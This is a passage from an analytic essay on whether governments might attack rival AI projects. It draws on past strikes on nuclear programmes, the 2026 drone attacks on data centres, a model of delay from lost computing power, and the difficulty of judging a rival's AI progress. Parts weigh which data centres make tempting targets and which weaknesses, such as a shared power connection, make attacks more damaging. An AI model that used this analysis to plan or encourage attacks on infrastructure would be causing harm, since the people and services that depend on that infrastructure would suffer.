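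Baghdad had seen more than two years of hostile acts and public warnings, but none of them showed when an attack would come. The best clue to timing was the reactor's start-up. Bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material towards Baghdad, so Israel had reason to act sooner. Lewis had worked this out, and he wrote after the raid that his talks had left him in no doubt of it. Begin also faced an election on June 30, 1981, and feared that his opponents would not attack if they won. But an approaching election had probably made Lyndon Johnson more cautious in 1964, so an election date helps predict an attack only if one knows what the leader and the likely successor want. *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, by Fields, reports the view that the raid pushed Iraq's programme underground rather than delaying it, but that is a separate question from whether the raid could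 have been foreseen.

### Israel and Syria, 2007

Begin's decision became known as the Begin Doctrine, under which Israel will do whatever it must to keep hostile governments in the region from getting nuclear weapons. The Center for Israel Education's *June 7, 1981* describes Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor as another use of the doctrine. Only the very few people who knew about the reactor could have used the doctrine to predict that attack.

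In spring 2007 Israeli officials brought Washington photographs of a nearly finished reactor in the desert of eastern Syria. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American analysts were confident that the building held a reactor, but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for separating plutonium from the spent fuel. In July Bush told Olmert that he preferred diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Olmert made clear that this would not satisfy Israel, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on September 6.

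A few senior people in Washington thus had several months' warning, but the public had none. Syria had kept the reactor secret, so there were no inspections, no newspaper debate about how close it was to a bomb, and no public Israeli demand to close it. Both governments also said little afterwards. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, but did not mention a reactor, and Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack until 2018. Because neither side described the raid, it was easier for Syria to ignore, and Syria did not retaliate.

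Olmert's request, like Kennedy's approach to Khrushchev, sought help from a stronger or better placed power and was refused, but only Israel went on to attack. Israel could destroy its target, a single building, with a few aircraft and believed its survival was at stake. American planners faced several sites deep inside China, and their own experts had told them a Chinese bomb was tolerable. An official who learned of such a request would therefore need to know whether the government could act alone and how badly it wanted to.

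### Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025

Several signs of the attack on Iran in June 2025 were public beforehand, though the date was not. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, reported at the end of May that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Israeli leaders said that Iran was close to a bomb, although American intelligence had assessed in March that it was not building one. Israel had also damaged Iran's air defences in October 2024, so an attack looked easier than it had for years.

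In March President Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, proposing negotiations with a two-month limit. Talks began on April 12. On May 20 CNN reported new American intelligence that Israel was preparing to strike Iranian nuclear facilities, though officials were unsure whether its leaders had made a final decision. On June 11 Washington ordered some staff out of its embassy in Baghdad and allowed military families to leave bases in the region. On June 12 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, the first such finding in almost twenty years. Israel attacked early on June 13.

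The withdrawal of staff was the clearest public sign, and it came little more than a day before the attack. Observers could also read it as pressure on Iran before the next round of talks, due on June 15. Iran's leaders seem not to have expected an attack before that meeting, and Israel killed several senior commanders in their homes.

Outsiders then misjudged the American attack. On June 19 the White House said Trump would decide "within the next two weeks" whether to join in. American bombers struck three nuclear sites on June 22. Amateur flight trackers had watched bombers fly west across the Pacific, but those were decoys, and the bombers that attacked flew east.

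An analyst who treated each threat or act of sabotage against Iran's nuclear programme as a sign of an imminent strike would have raised many false alarms. In September 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line across a picture of a bomb at the United Nations to show how much enrichment Israel would tolerate, but nearly thirteen years passed before Israel attacked the programme from the air. During the dispute Iran also suffered sabotage, including the Stuxnet computer worm, and the killing of several of its scientists.

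The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. As in June 2025, negotiations were in progress. The United States had spent weeks openly assembling ships and aircraft in the region, so outsiders had more military evidence than before the June attack, but the build-up could still have been meant to win concessions. Together, the two attacks suggest that a scheduled round of talks is weak evidence that no attack is coming. They also suggest that a government may need less persuading to attack a programme it has attacked before.

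### What predicted attacks from 1941 to 2000

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They counted a use of force as an attack only if a state had approved it and it was meant to delay the target's acquisition of a bomb. They included attacks in both war and peacetime, then tested statistically what distinguished these cases from others.

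Governments were more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, when the two countries had fought each other before, when the country seeking a bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two had opposed foreign policy interests. Fuhrmann and Kreps think these conditions made a rival's bomb seem especially threatening. They did not find that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back. Governments accepted serious consequences when they believed the target might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways.

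The American deliberations of 1964 and the Israeli attack of 1981 both fit this statistical finding, though they don't show that an attack's drawbacks never matter. Robert Johnson gave a good deal of weight to both retaliation and foreign opinion in 1964, but he had already concluded that a Chinese bomb would be a limited threat, and the drawbacks of an attack matter more when its benefit is small. Israel expected condemnation in 1981 and attacked anyway, because its leaders thought the danger far greater.

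The link with earlier fighting is fairly secure in these data, but its size is very uncertain. Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated the effect of violent conflict at 2.845 on their model's scale, with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95% range of about 0.9 to 4.8. Fox and colleagues got the same estimate in 2020 when they reran the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not test the result on new cases.

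A more serious limit is that researchers can count an attack that was considered but never carried out only if someone left a record and a government released it. Kennedy's interest in attacking China was first documented publicly in 1988, and that same year Bundy dismissed it as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Documents released later showed that officials had done a good deal of planning. The American archives are far more open than the Soviet or Chinese ones, so the count probably misses many attacks that Moscow or Beijing considered and dropped.

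The study also groups actual attacks with cases in which governments only seriously considered attacking. This helps explain why governments consider attacks, but not why some go ahead, which is what an analyst needs to know once a government is already considering one. Wartime attacks are a further complication, because a country already bombing its enemy risks much less by also bombing a reactor. The data end in 2000, so they exclude the later attacks on Syria and Iran, and they concern targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons.

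Even a perfect version of the model would be of little use for predicting timing. By 1955, the United States and China had already fought in Korea, China was highly autocratic, and the two countries' interests were as opposed as they were in 1964. Analysts can use these conditions to identify pairs of countries to watch over decades.

If the same pattern held for AI, it would point more strongly to an American attack on a Chinese project than to a Chinese attack on an American one, because the United States is not a highly autocratic target. But both countries now have nuclear weapons, so either attack would fall outside the cases Fuhrmann and Kreps studied.

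### The signs compared

The table shows what was visible before each decision. "Public warning" means evidence that an attentive person without access to secrets could have used, and "private warning" means what a well-placed foreign government knew.

| | US and China, 1963–64 | Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Israel and Syria, 2007 | Israel, US and Iran, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
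| Public threat or deadline | Hints in 1963 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approach to another government | Moscow and Taipei | Washington and foreign Communist parties | Paris, Rome and Washington | Washington | Israel consulted Washington |
| Earlier sabotage or killings | None known | None known, but open border fighting | Yes | None known | Yes |
| Military activity | Spy flights | Bomber moves, practice strikes, stand-down | Spy flights | None seen in public | American bombers moved within range |
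| Staff withdrawn | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Talks under way or on offer | Test ban talks, without China | Yes | Diplomacy had failed | No | Yes |
| Private warning | Moscow, from May 1963 | Washington, from spring 1969 | Washington, nearly eleven months | Washington, several months | Washington, weeks or more |
| Public warning | About a year | Several months | Two years of threats, no date | None | Months of threats, one day of stronger signs |
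| Outcome | No attack | No attack on nuclear sites | Attack | Attack | Attack |

Every government in the table approached another one beforehand, including the two that never attacked, so an approach alone did not distinguish the cases. What officials said could still help distinguish them. Begin and Olmert described a danger they would not live with, whereas Bundy asked Dobrynin for a discussion and Davydov asked a hypothetical question. Threats and military activity also appeared both in cases that ended in an attack and in cases that did not. The Soviet Union moved bombers and practised strikes but did not attack China's nuclear sites, while Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor without any publicly visible preparation.

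Sabotage and killings preceded two of the three attacks and occurred in neither of the two cases without an attack, but five cases are too few to trust this pattern. A sign that appeared in two of the five cases by chance would have a 30% chance of appearing only before attacks, so an analyst who tried a dozen signs would probably find several that seemed to predict attacks. In Iran, sabotage also went on for well over a decade before the strikes, so for years it was a sign of hostility but not of an imminent air attack.

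The withdrawal of staff in 2025 is easier to explain as real preparation, because a government that expects retaliation wants its people out of range. But it came very late, and governments also withdraw staff when they fear an attack by someone else. A state planning covert sabotage would have little reason to withdraw staff.

Private warning was much better than public warning before the attacks on Iraq and Syria. Israel wanted American help, or at least tolerance, so it told Washington what it feared. A government planning to attack an AI project might need to consult fewer people, especially if it used a cyberattack, which would not cross an ally's airspace. It would have even less reason to tell outsiders if the attack depended on a hidden flaw in the target's network, because the owner could fix the flaw if word got out.

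The timing of an attack is also harder to predict for an AI project than for a reactor. A reactor is in a known place, and attacking it becomes much more dangerous for people nearby once its fuel is loaded. Lewis could use that event to estimate when Israel would act. The nearest equivalent for AI may be the end of a training run, after which the owner can copy the finished model to other sites. A rival would have reason to attack before then, but outsiders seldom know when a run will end or whether its result will matter.

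No inspectorate like the IAEA publishes measurements of AI projects or declares a country in breach. The public evidence of progress comes mostly from the companies. An analyst trying to predict an attack would have to guess which secret estimate had alarmed the rival government, and that estimate could be as mistaken as the American belief about Chinese plutonium.

The order of events may also differ for an AI project. Israel's opponents could treat the 1979 explosions in France as a warning, because the reactor survived and Israel bombed it two years later. Against an AI project, sabotage might be the whole attack, and outsiders might notice nothing until it was over.

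## Whether an attack could stop an AI project

A government that expects an attack to fail has little reason to prepare one. An analyst looking for preparations therefore needs to estimate both what an attack could achieve and what the government thinks it could achieve. Attacks on nuclear programmes have more often delayed them than ended them, so much of an attack's value would depend on how long the delay lasted and what the attacker could do in that time.

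In the earlier example of a large shift in power, a permanent victory was worth 3.5 to the declining state, and fighting a war would lose it 1.8. An attack that only delays the rival saves the state at most 0.35 for each year of delay. A three-year delay would save about 1, which is too little to justify a war. If covert sabotage lost the state 0.5 and carried no other risk, a two-year delay would be enough to justify it. A government that expects a short delay may therefore rule out strikes and still approve sabotage.

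### Delay in nuclear programmes

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route to a nuclear bomb, but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later, when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work. Iraq never built a bomb, and supporters of the raid give it much of the credit.

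After Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear complex, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money there, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point. The article uses the raid to illustrate what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the "preventive war paradox", in which an attack succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

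The dispute is partly about what Iraq would have done with the reactor. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center policy brief, says that Iraq intended to use Osirak to gain know-how, not to produce plutonium for weapons. Iraq could then use that know-how if it later acquired a more suitable reactor outside international inspection. Other sceptics argue that Iraq's suppliers would probably have cut off the fuel if it had tried to make plutonium illegally. If they are right, the raid destroyed a reactor that was already a poor route to the bomb. Defenders of the raid can answer that a working reactor might have helped Iraq gain expertise sooner, though nobody can test that.

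The brief also suggests the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may decide rebuilding is too expensive, or fail to find a supplier. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster, and an attack may persuade its leaders that they need a bomb to prevent another one. Braut-Hegghammer offers this as a plausible hypothesis, since there are very few cases. On this reasoning, the United States would be a poor target for an attack on AI because it has the staff, money and technical knowledge to rebuild. China also has the staff, but it relies more on foreign chips, so some losses would be harder to replace.

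Experts disagree about how much Stuxnet, the best-known act of digital sabotage, delayed Iran's nuclear program. Stuxnet is a computer worm, discovered in 2010, that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz in Iran. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that the worm might have destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges there. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, though other experts doubted that estimate.

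Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) found the evidence of damage from the Stuxnet worm circumstantial and inconclusive. She argued that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and that it may even have benefited Iran. One of her reasons, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013), is that the worm revealed weaknesses that Iran might otherwise not have found. The number of Iranian centrifuges also rose after the worm's discovery.

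An article from the Cato Institute notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. The stock might have grown faster without the Stuxnet worm, so this growth does not prove that the worm failed. The article also quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who thought Stuxnet had at best temporarily slowed enrichment. A temporary delay can still be valuable if the attacker has a use for it. *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, argues that the sabotage helped hold back enrichment long enough for diplomats to reach the 2015 nuclear agreement.

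Leaders may remember Stuxnet as more effective than it was. *Stuxnet, revisited (again)* argues that the operation still shapes how people think about the strategic importance of cyberattacks. A leader who believes Stuxnet crippled Iran's nuclear programme may approve similar sabotage against an AI project, even if the evidence would support expecting only a modest effect.

### The attacks on data centres in 2026

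In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centres during wars that had begun for other reasons. None of the attacks was an attempt to stop a rival from reaching AGI, so they are poor evidence of whether a government would start a conflict over AI. They do show what happens to computing services when drones hit the buildings.

Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain in early March, days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

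Six months later Amazon had still not restored its service in Bahrain. On September 15 it said it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones, groups of facilities designed to fail separately. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for finishing. It has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, so it kept growing overall while its Gulf customers moved elsewhere.

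Russia attacked Ukrainian data centres in September and called the attacks a "mandatory digital detox", according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. Between October 8 and 11, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six main data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Kyiv described the strikes as retaliation for the Russian attacks. They also fitted Ukraine's wider campaign against the Russian economy, which had not previously included data centres, as Benson (2026) points out in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*.

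The attacks shut down Yandex's sites in Sasovo and near Vladimir and disabled part of a third in Kaluga. Russians lost access to taxis, payments, maps and email, because many banks and shops also used Yandex's infrastructure. Yandex had regularly practised shutting one data centre and moving its work to the other five, but after the third attack it had no spare capacity left.

Recovery was faster than in the Gulf but incomplete. The facilities hit in October, including one belonging to Sber, Russia's largest bank, held about 11% of the country's data centre capacity. By November 11 most services were working again, but full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud data and lost the rest permanently. The company said customers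 who had switched on automated backups lost nothing, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026).

The effect on Yandex's AI work is much less certain. Its three supercomputers, which it uses to train language models, were at two of the sites the drones hit. Four computing specialists interviewed soon afterwards were convinced that its computing capacity had been seriously damaged. They feared that smoke had reached the electronics and that replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). On October 26 Yandex said that all three machines were undamaged and that it was installing them at new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026).

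Yandex had a strong interest in reassuring its customers and investors, and three days later it withdrew its financial forecast for 2026. Even if its account is accurate, the move took the machines away from training for a time. The specialists' mistake, if they made one, also matters for predicting further attacks, because an attacker can photograph a burnt roof without learning whether the chips below it still work. It may attack again because it can't tell that it has succeeded, or stop because it wrongly believes that it has.

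In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Martin expected the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race. He cited an estimate that Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Losing some capacity could weaken Russia, but no frontier project depended on Yandex.

### A model of lost computing power

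One quantitative model estimates how far attacks on data centres would delay superintelligence in the United States or China. It starts with a forecast of each country's computing power and a level that a project would need to reach superintelligence. It then removes part of the forecast computing power and calculates the delay. Better software reduces the number of chips needed for a given result, but in the model, software improves more slowly when researchers have fewer chips for experiments.

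The model varies the share of computing power that an attacker destroys and whether the attacks are repeated. A single attack has little effect, even if it destroys 90% of a country's computing power, because each year's new chips add more than the previous year's did. As a much simplified example, suppose that a country's computing power doubles every year, an attack destroys 90% of it, and new chips then arrive as planned. If the attacks are repeated, the attacker also destroys 90% of everything new. The lag is how far the country has fallen behind its original schedule.

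| Time after first attack | Planned computing power | After one attack | Lag | Under repeated attacks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 100 | 10 | 40 months | 10 | 40 months |
| 1 year | 200 | 110 | 10 months | 20 | 40 months |
| 2 years | 400 | 310 | 4 months | 40 | 40 months |
| 3 years | 800 | 710 | 2 months | 80 | 40 months |

The single attack is a disaster at first, but within a year the country has more chips than it had before the attack. Under repeated attacks, its computing power still grows but never catches up with its schedule. These figures count only chips. The country would also lose the experiments it could have run in the meantime, so its research might stay behind even after it had replaced the chips.

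In the full model, extensive attacks typically delay superintelligence by one to five years. In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by three years or less. Repeated attacks were the most effective, but they would mean a long war against a nuclear power. Even a delay of several years would require an attacker to hit dozens of sites, so the model gives little support to the idea that a small strike could be decisive.

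The defender can also regroup. In most countries, the available chips are spread among many companies, which use some of them to serve customers. After an attack, the government could take over the surviving chips and give 90% of them to the leading company for research. Suppose that this company had 30% of the country's computing power before the attack, and that the attack destroyed half the total. The company would then have 45% of the original total, 1.5 times what it had before. It would have less than before only if the attack destroyed more than two-thirds of the country's computing power. In the model, regrouping nearly cancels the effect of some large attacks, and a small attack can even leave the leading project with more computing power than it would have had without the attack.

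These results depend on the defender choosing to continue. The model assumes continued funding for new data centres, but private investors might refuse to build if they expected more attacks, and a government might not be able to replace them. A frightened public could also demand a halt. The model includes only damage to computing power and its supply, so it is of little use for judging an attack that killed researchers or corrupted an AI model without anyone noticing.

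An early attack on an AI project causes more delay than a later one because the rival has fewer chips and depends more on future deliveries. But early on, the attacker has the least evidence that the project is dangerous. Bas and Coe's account of nuclear programmes suggests that the pressure to attack rises when a project seems close to success, and by then an attack on an AI project would cause less delay. A government that understood this might attack sooner, on weaker evidence, or might give up on strikes and look for another way to protect itself.

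### What would shorten or lengthen the delay

Customers with automated backups lost no data in the recovery at Yandex, which suggests that a developer could preserve its model by keeping copies elsewhere. However, a company that saves its best model but loses most of its data centres may have to postpone training the next one because it lacks the chips, though it can still study the saved model or run it for a few users.

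Spare capacity and scattered sites help most when only a few sites fail. Yandex's drills prepared it to lose one data centre, and Amazon divides its regions into zones so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others working. An attacker can hit several sites at once, and CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* presents the Gulf attacks as evidence of this limit. The earlier calculation, in which spreading a project over four sites cut the chance of stopping it from 80% to 41%, assumed that each attack succeeded or failed independently. If one weakness exposed all four sites, the chance would stay at 80%.

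How a company arranges its computers also affects how easily it can recover from an attack. A source close to Yandex said that its three supercomputers worked independently, so the company could put them in different places. A project that trains one model across a single large cluster could not move the work as easily, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It would also need a new site with enough electricity. If a large data centre depends on one power connection and an attack damages it, undamaged chips may sit idle until engineers repair the connection.

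Chip scarcity probably lengthens a delay more than anything else does. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100s, American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace under sanctions. Deliveries of other equipment for the damaged sites could take up to six months, and Russian companies expected the shortage to raise prices, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). An American company could buy replacements more easily, but if many data centres needed them at once, it would have to compete with other buyers for the same factories' output. China would be in between, because it has its own chip industry but limited access to the best foreign products.

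The value of a delay also depends on how far behind the attacker is. If China is eight months behind the United States and an attack delays every American project by a year, China moves four months ahead, provided that retaliation does not destroy its own data centres. A country three years behind would still be second or third after the same delay. Attacking a single American company would achieve less, because its American competitors could take the lead.

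Open-weight models also limit what an attack could achieve. They have recently trailed the best closed models by about four months, and an attack on their developer would not remove the copies that others have already downloaded. A government trying to keep a certain capability from a rival might therefore gain only months before the rival, or somebody else, had it anyway. The delay would be worth more if the government feared a much more advanced system that no open-weight model could match.

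American companies' data centres abroad may be the most tempting targets because an attacker can damage them without striking US territory. Such an attack may fall below Mueller's threshold for a serious risk of nuclear retaliation. Iran hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, and in October its security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables there would be targets again if fighting resumed. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such facilities may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

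Microsoft, Google and Oracle operate data centres in the Gulf, as Amazon does. Iran has explicitly threatened the planned Stargate UAE campus, which was originally meant to cover ten square miles. The UAE is reportedly reviewing that project and is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. If companies run only customer services in the region, an attack there would disrupt those services but leave the companies' research largely intact. But an attacker could delay a frontier project without striking American territory if companies moved a large share of their training there.

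## Whether a rival's AI progress can be judged from outside

A government considering an attack would want to know how far its rival had got, because the timing of an attack matters so much. It would have to decide when to attack based on an estimate made mostly from outside, while the rival tried to keep its work secret.

### What outsiders can measure

Computing power is the easiest part of an AI project to estimate. Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that most advanced AI chips come from a short supply chain, in which American designers such as Nvidia depend on factories in Taiwan and South Korea and on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Large data centres are also easy to see, so companies and governments can and do make informed estimates of how much computing power others have.

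Even an exact count of chips would leave a lot unknown. Brundage notes that outsiders can't always tell who controls a data centre, because a company may run one in another country. They also can't see how good the owner's algorithms are. Suppose an intelligence agency knows that a rival has between 80,000 and 120,000 chips for training, but the rival's unpublished methods could make each chip one to four times as productive as the agency assumes. The rival could then have the equivalent of 80,000 to 480,000 chips, and even a perfect count would leave a fourfold range.

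Released models are better evidence, since anyone can test them and the results reflect the developer's software as well as its hardware. But a laboratory may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested abilities useful for AI research, reports that even public models are becoming harder to judge. Once models can solve nearly all of a test, it no longer distinguishes between them, and harder tests take longer to build and mark.

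Outsiders know least about new algorithms, unreleased models and how much AI is speeding up a laboratory's research. That speed-up matters most for preventive action, because supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) propose fully automated AI research as the red line.

### Missed breakthroughs and imagined ones

A government that relies on threats of sabotage has to notice a dangerous project in time and leave harmless ones alone. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, an essay in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argues that neither Washington nor Beijing can do this reliably. American spies might miss a powerful new model architecture in China, and Washington might not respond until China had superintelligence. Or American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was surging ahead, and order sabotage even though the chips were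 for a national cloud computing service.

Arnold's main reason is that governments watch chips, computing power and data centres, while progress may come from algorithms, architectures and more efficient use of data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. A government can therefore miss an advance in software, but R1 did not put China ahead, and its release made the advance public. A larger advance kept secret would be a harder test of a government's ability to judge a rival's progress, but there is no public record of one.

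Progress may also come in bursts that are over before an intelligence service has understood them. China would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that develop frontier models, some of them at several sites. Arnold thinks China still has an easier task than the United States, because security at American laboratories is lax. Chinese companies publish many of their models but are harder to infiltrate, so Washington may understand those models well while knowing little about the laboratories that make them.

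Spying can make the rivalry worse, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may learn how to build it too. A government that fears sabotage has reason to spread false information that understates its progress, while American companies have reason to overstate theirs to investors. An analyst may therefore have to correct for both biases without knowing how large either is.

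A government can reduce one of Arnold's two errors by accepting more of the other. The table gives an example with invented numbers, in which the government starts out, before any alarm, thinking there is a 10% chance that its rival is close to a breakthrough.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Real breakthroughs that set it off | Harmless projects that set it off | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
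| Loose | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Strict | 50% | 5% | 53% |
| Strict, with better intelligence | 90% | 5% | 67% |

In the earlier example of a government unsure whether its rival's project was real, war made sense only if the probability that it was real exceeded about 58%, and milder sabotage only if it exceeded about 33%. An alarm under the loose rule leaves the probability below both thresholds. An alarm under the strict rule justifies sabotage but not war, though nearly half of such alarms would be false and the government would miss half of the real breakthroughs. Only better intelligence reduces both false alarms and missed breakthroughs. In this example, it also makes war look justified after an alarm, even though one alarm in three would still be false.

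Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict but reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem. Their proposed remedy is the inspections that MAIM's supporters hope to obtain. They also argue that rivals would have time to act, because most projections have automated research taking months to years to produce superintelligence, rather than the days or weeks that critics say are possible.

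Hendrycks and Khoja are right that dropping MAIM would not make anyone's laboratories easier to see. But a government that has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects will be under more pressure to act on a doubtful alarm. Whether MAIM helps therefore depends a good deal on whether inspections begin before the first serious alarm. The months or years that Hendrycks and Khoja count on start when automated research does, and a rival would lose some of that time before realising it had begun.

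### What an evaluator found inside Anthropic

In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic let METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, look for this kind of acceleration. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

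Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times the old rate would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

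That uncertainty is large for a rival government. In the earlier example of a leader eight months ahead, doubling the leader's research speed widened the gap to 20 months' work after a year. At 1.3 times its old speed, the gap would be about 12 months' work, and at three times it would be 32. A government might sensibly wait if the gap were going to be 12 months and be badly frightened if it were going to be 32, and evaluators with eleven weeks of inside access could not confidently rule out either.

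The cause was also uncertain. METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's own researchers did not agree on how much was due to AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A foreign analyst counting Anthropic's chips would therefore have had little reason to suspect that anything had changed.

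Stolen documents could have misled that analyst as well. In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, because faster work by staff doesn't make a training run finish sooner or an idea succeed. A spy who obtained only the polls might have reported a speed-up six times larger than METR's estimate. METR (2026) had already found, when reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in May, that a staff survey provided little information about the overall level of risk.

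Anthropic's public statements were calmer than its private ones. In the public version of its August risk report, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just under double, and it considered it plausible that the overall speed-up had exceeded double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

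METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The public could therefore check very little of the assessment. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe where redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than they ideally should. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

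An official in Beijing would have to trust an American nonprofit's reading of evidence that an American company had withheld. The official might also see only a headline. AP (2026) summarized the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, a sentence that left out the range and the fact that it applied to well-specified tasks. The assessment was still far better evidence than a foreign government would normally have, and it reached the public about a year after the acceleration began.

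### Whether faster progress would steady matters

In a volume written with colleagues, Sarah Kreps expects AI progress to be harder to judge than nuclear forces, because there are no missiles to count and progress is hidden in data, code and private computing clusters. Her concern is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. The dilemma is worst when governments can't tell defensive steps from offensive ones. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps therefore argues that a fast, open AI race is better than a long and uncertain one.

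She also expects AGI to reduce this uncertainty once it exists. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions, and so make fewer mistakes in a crisis.

Brundage thinks the speed of AI progress is itself a danger. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to build military contacts, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. Brundage also argues that competition leads companies to cut corners, citing the fact that outside testers now often get days or weeks with a new model before release, while some companies used to hold models back for many months. He fears that a government in a similar hurry could strike on incomplete information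 because it thought its chance to act was about to pass.

Suppose a government's information about its rival is always six months old. If the rival's research doubles in speed, the government is unaware of as much progress as the rival used to make in a year, so each estimate is worse. But if AGI was five years away at the old pace, it is now two and a half years away, so the government has to rely on these estimates for half as long.

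Kreps's case depends on her assumption that governments can see a fair amount, such as published test results, the size of computing clusters and basic facts about new models. She admits that a state which opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so she was comparing a quick race with a very long wait. METR's findings describe a faster race in which outsiders received the conclusion but little of the evidence. A company whose methods are giving it a lead also has more reason than before to hide them. That supports Brundage for now. Slowing down might still not be enough, because a slower race with the same secrecy would give governments more time to talk but also keep them guessing for longer.

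### Whether inspection could help

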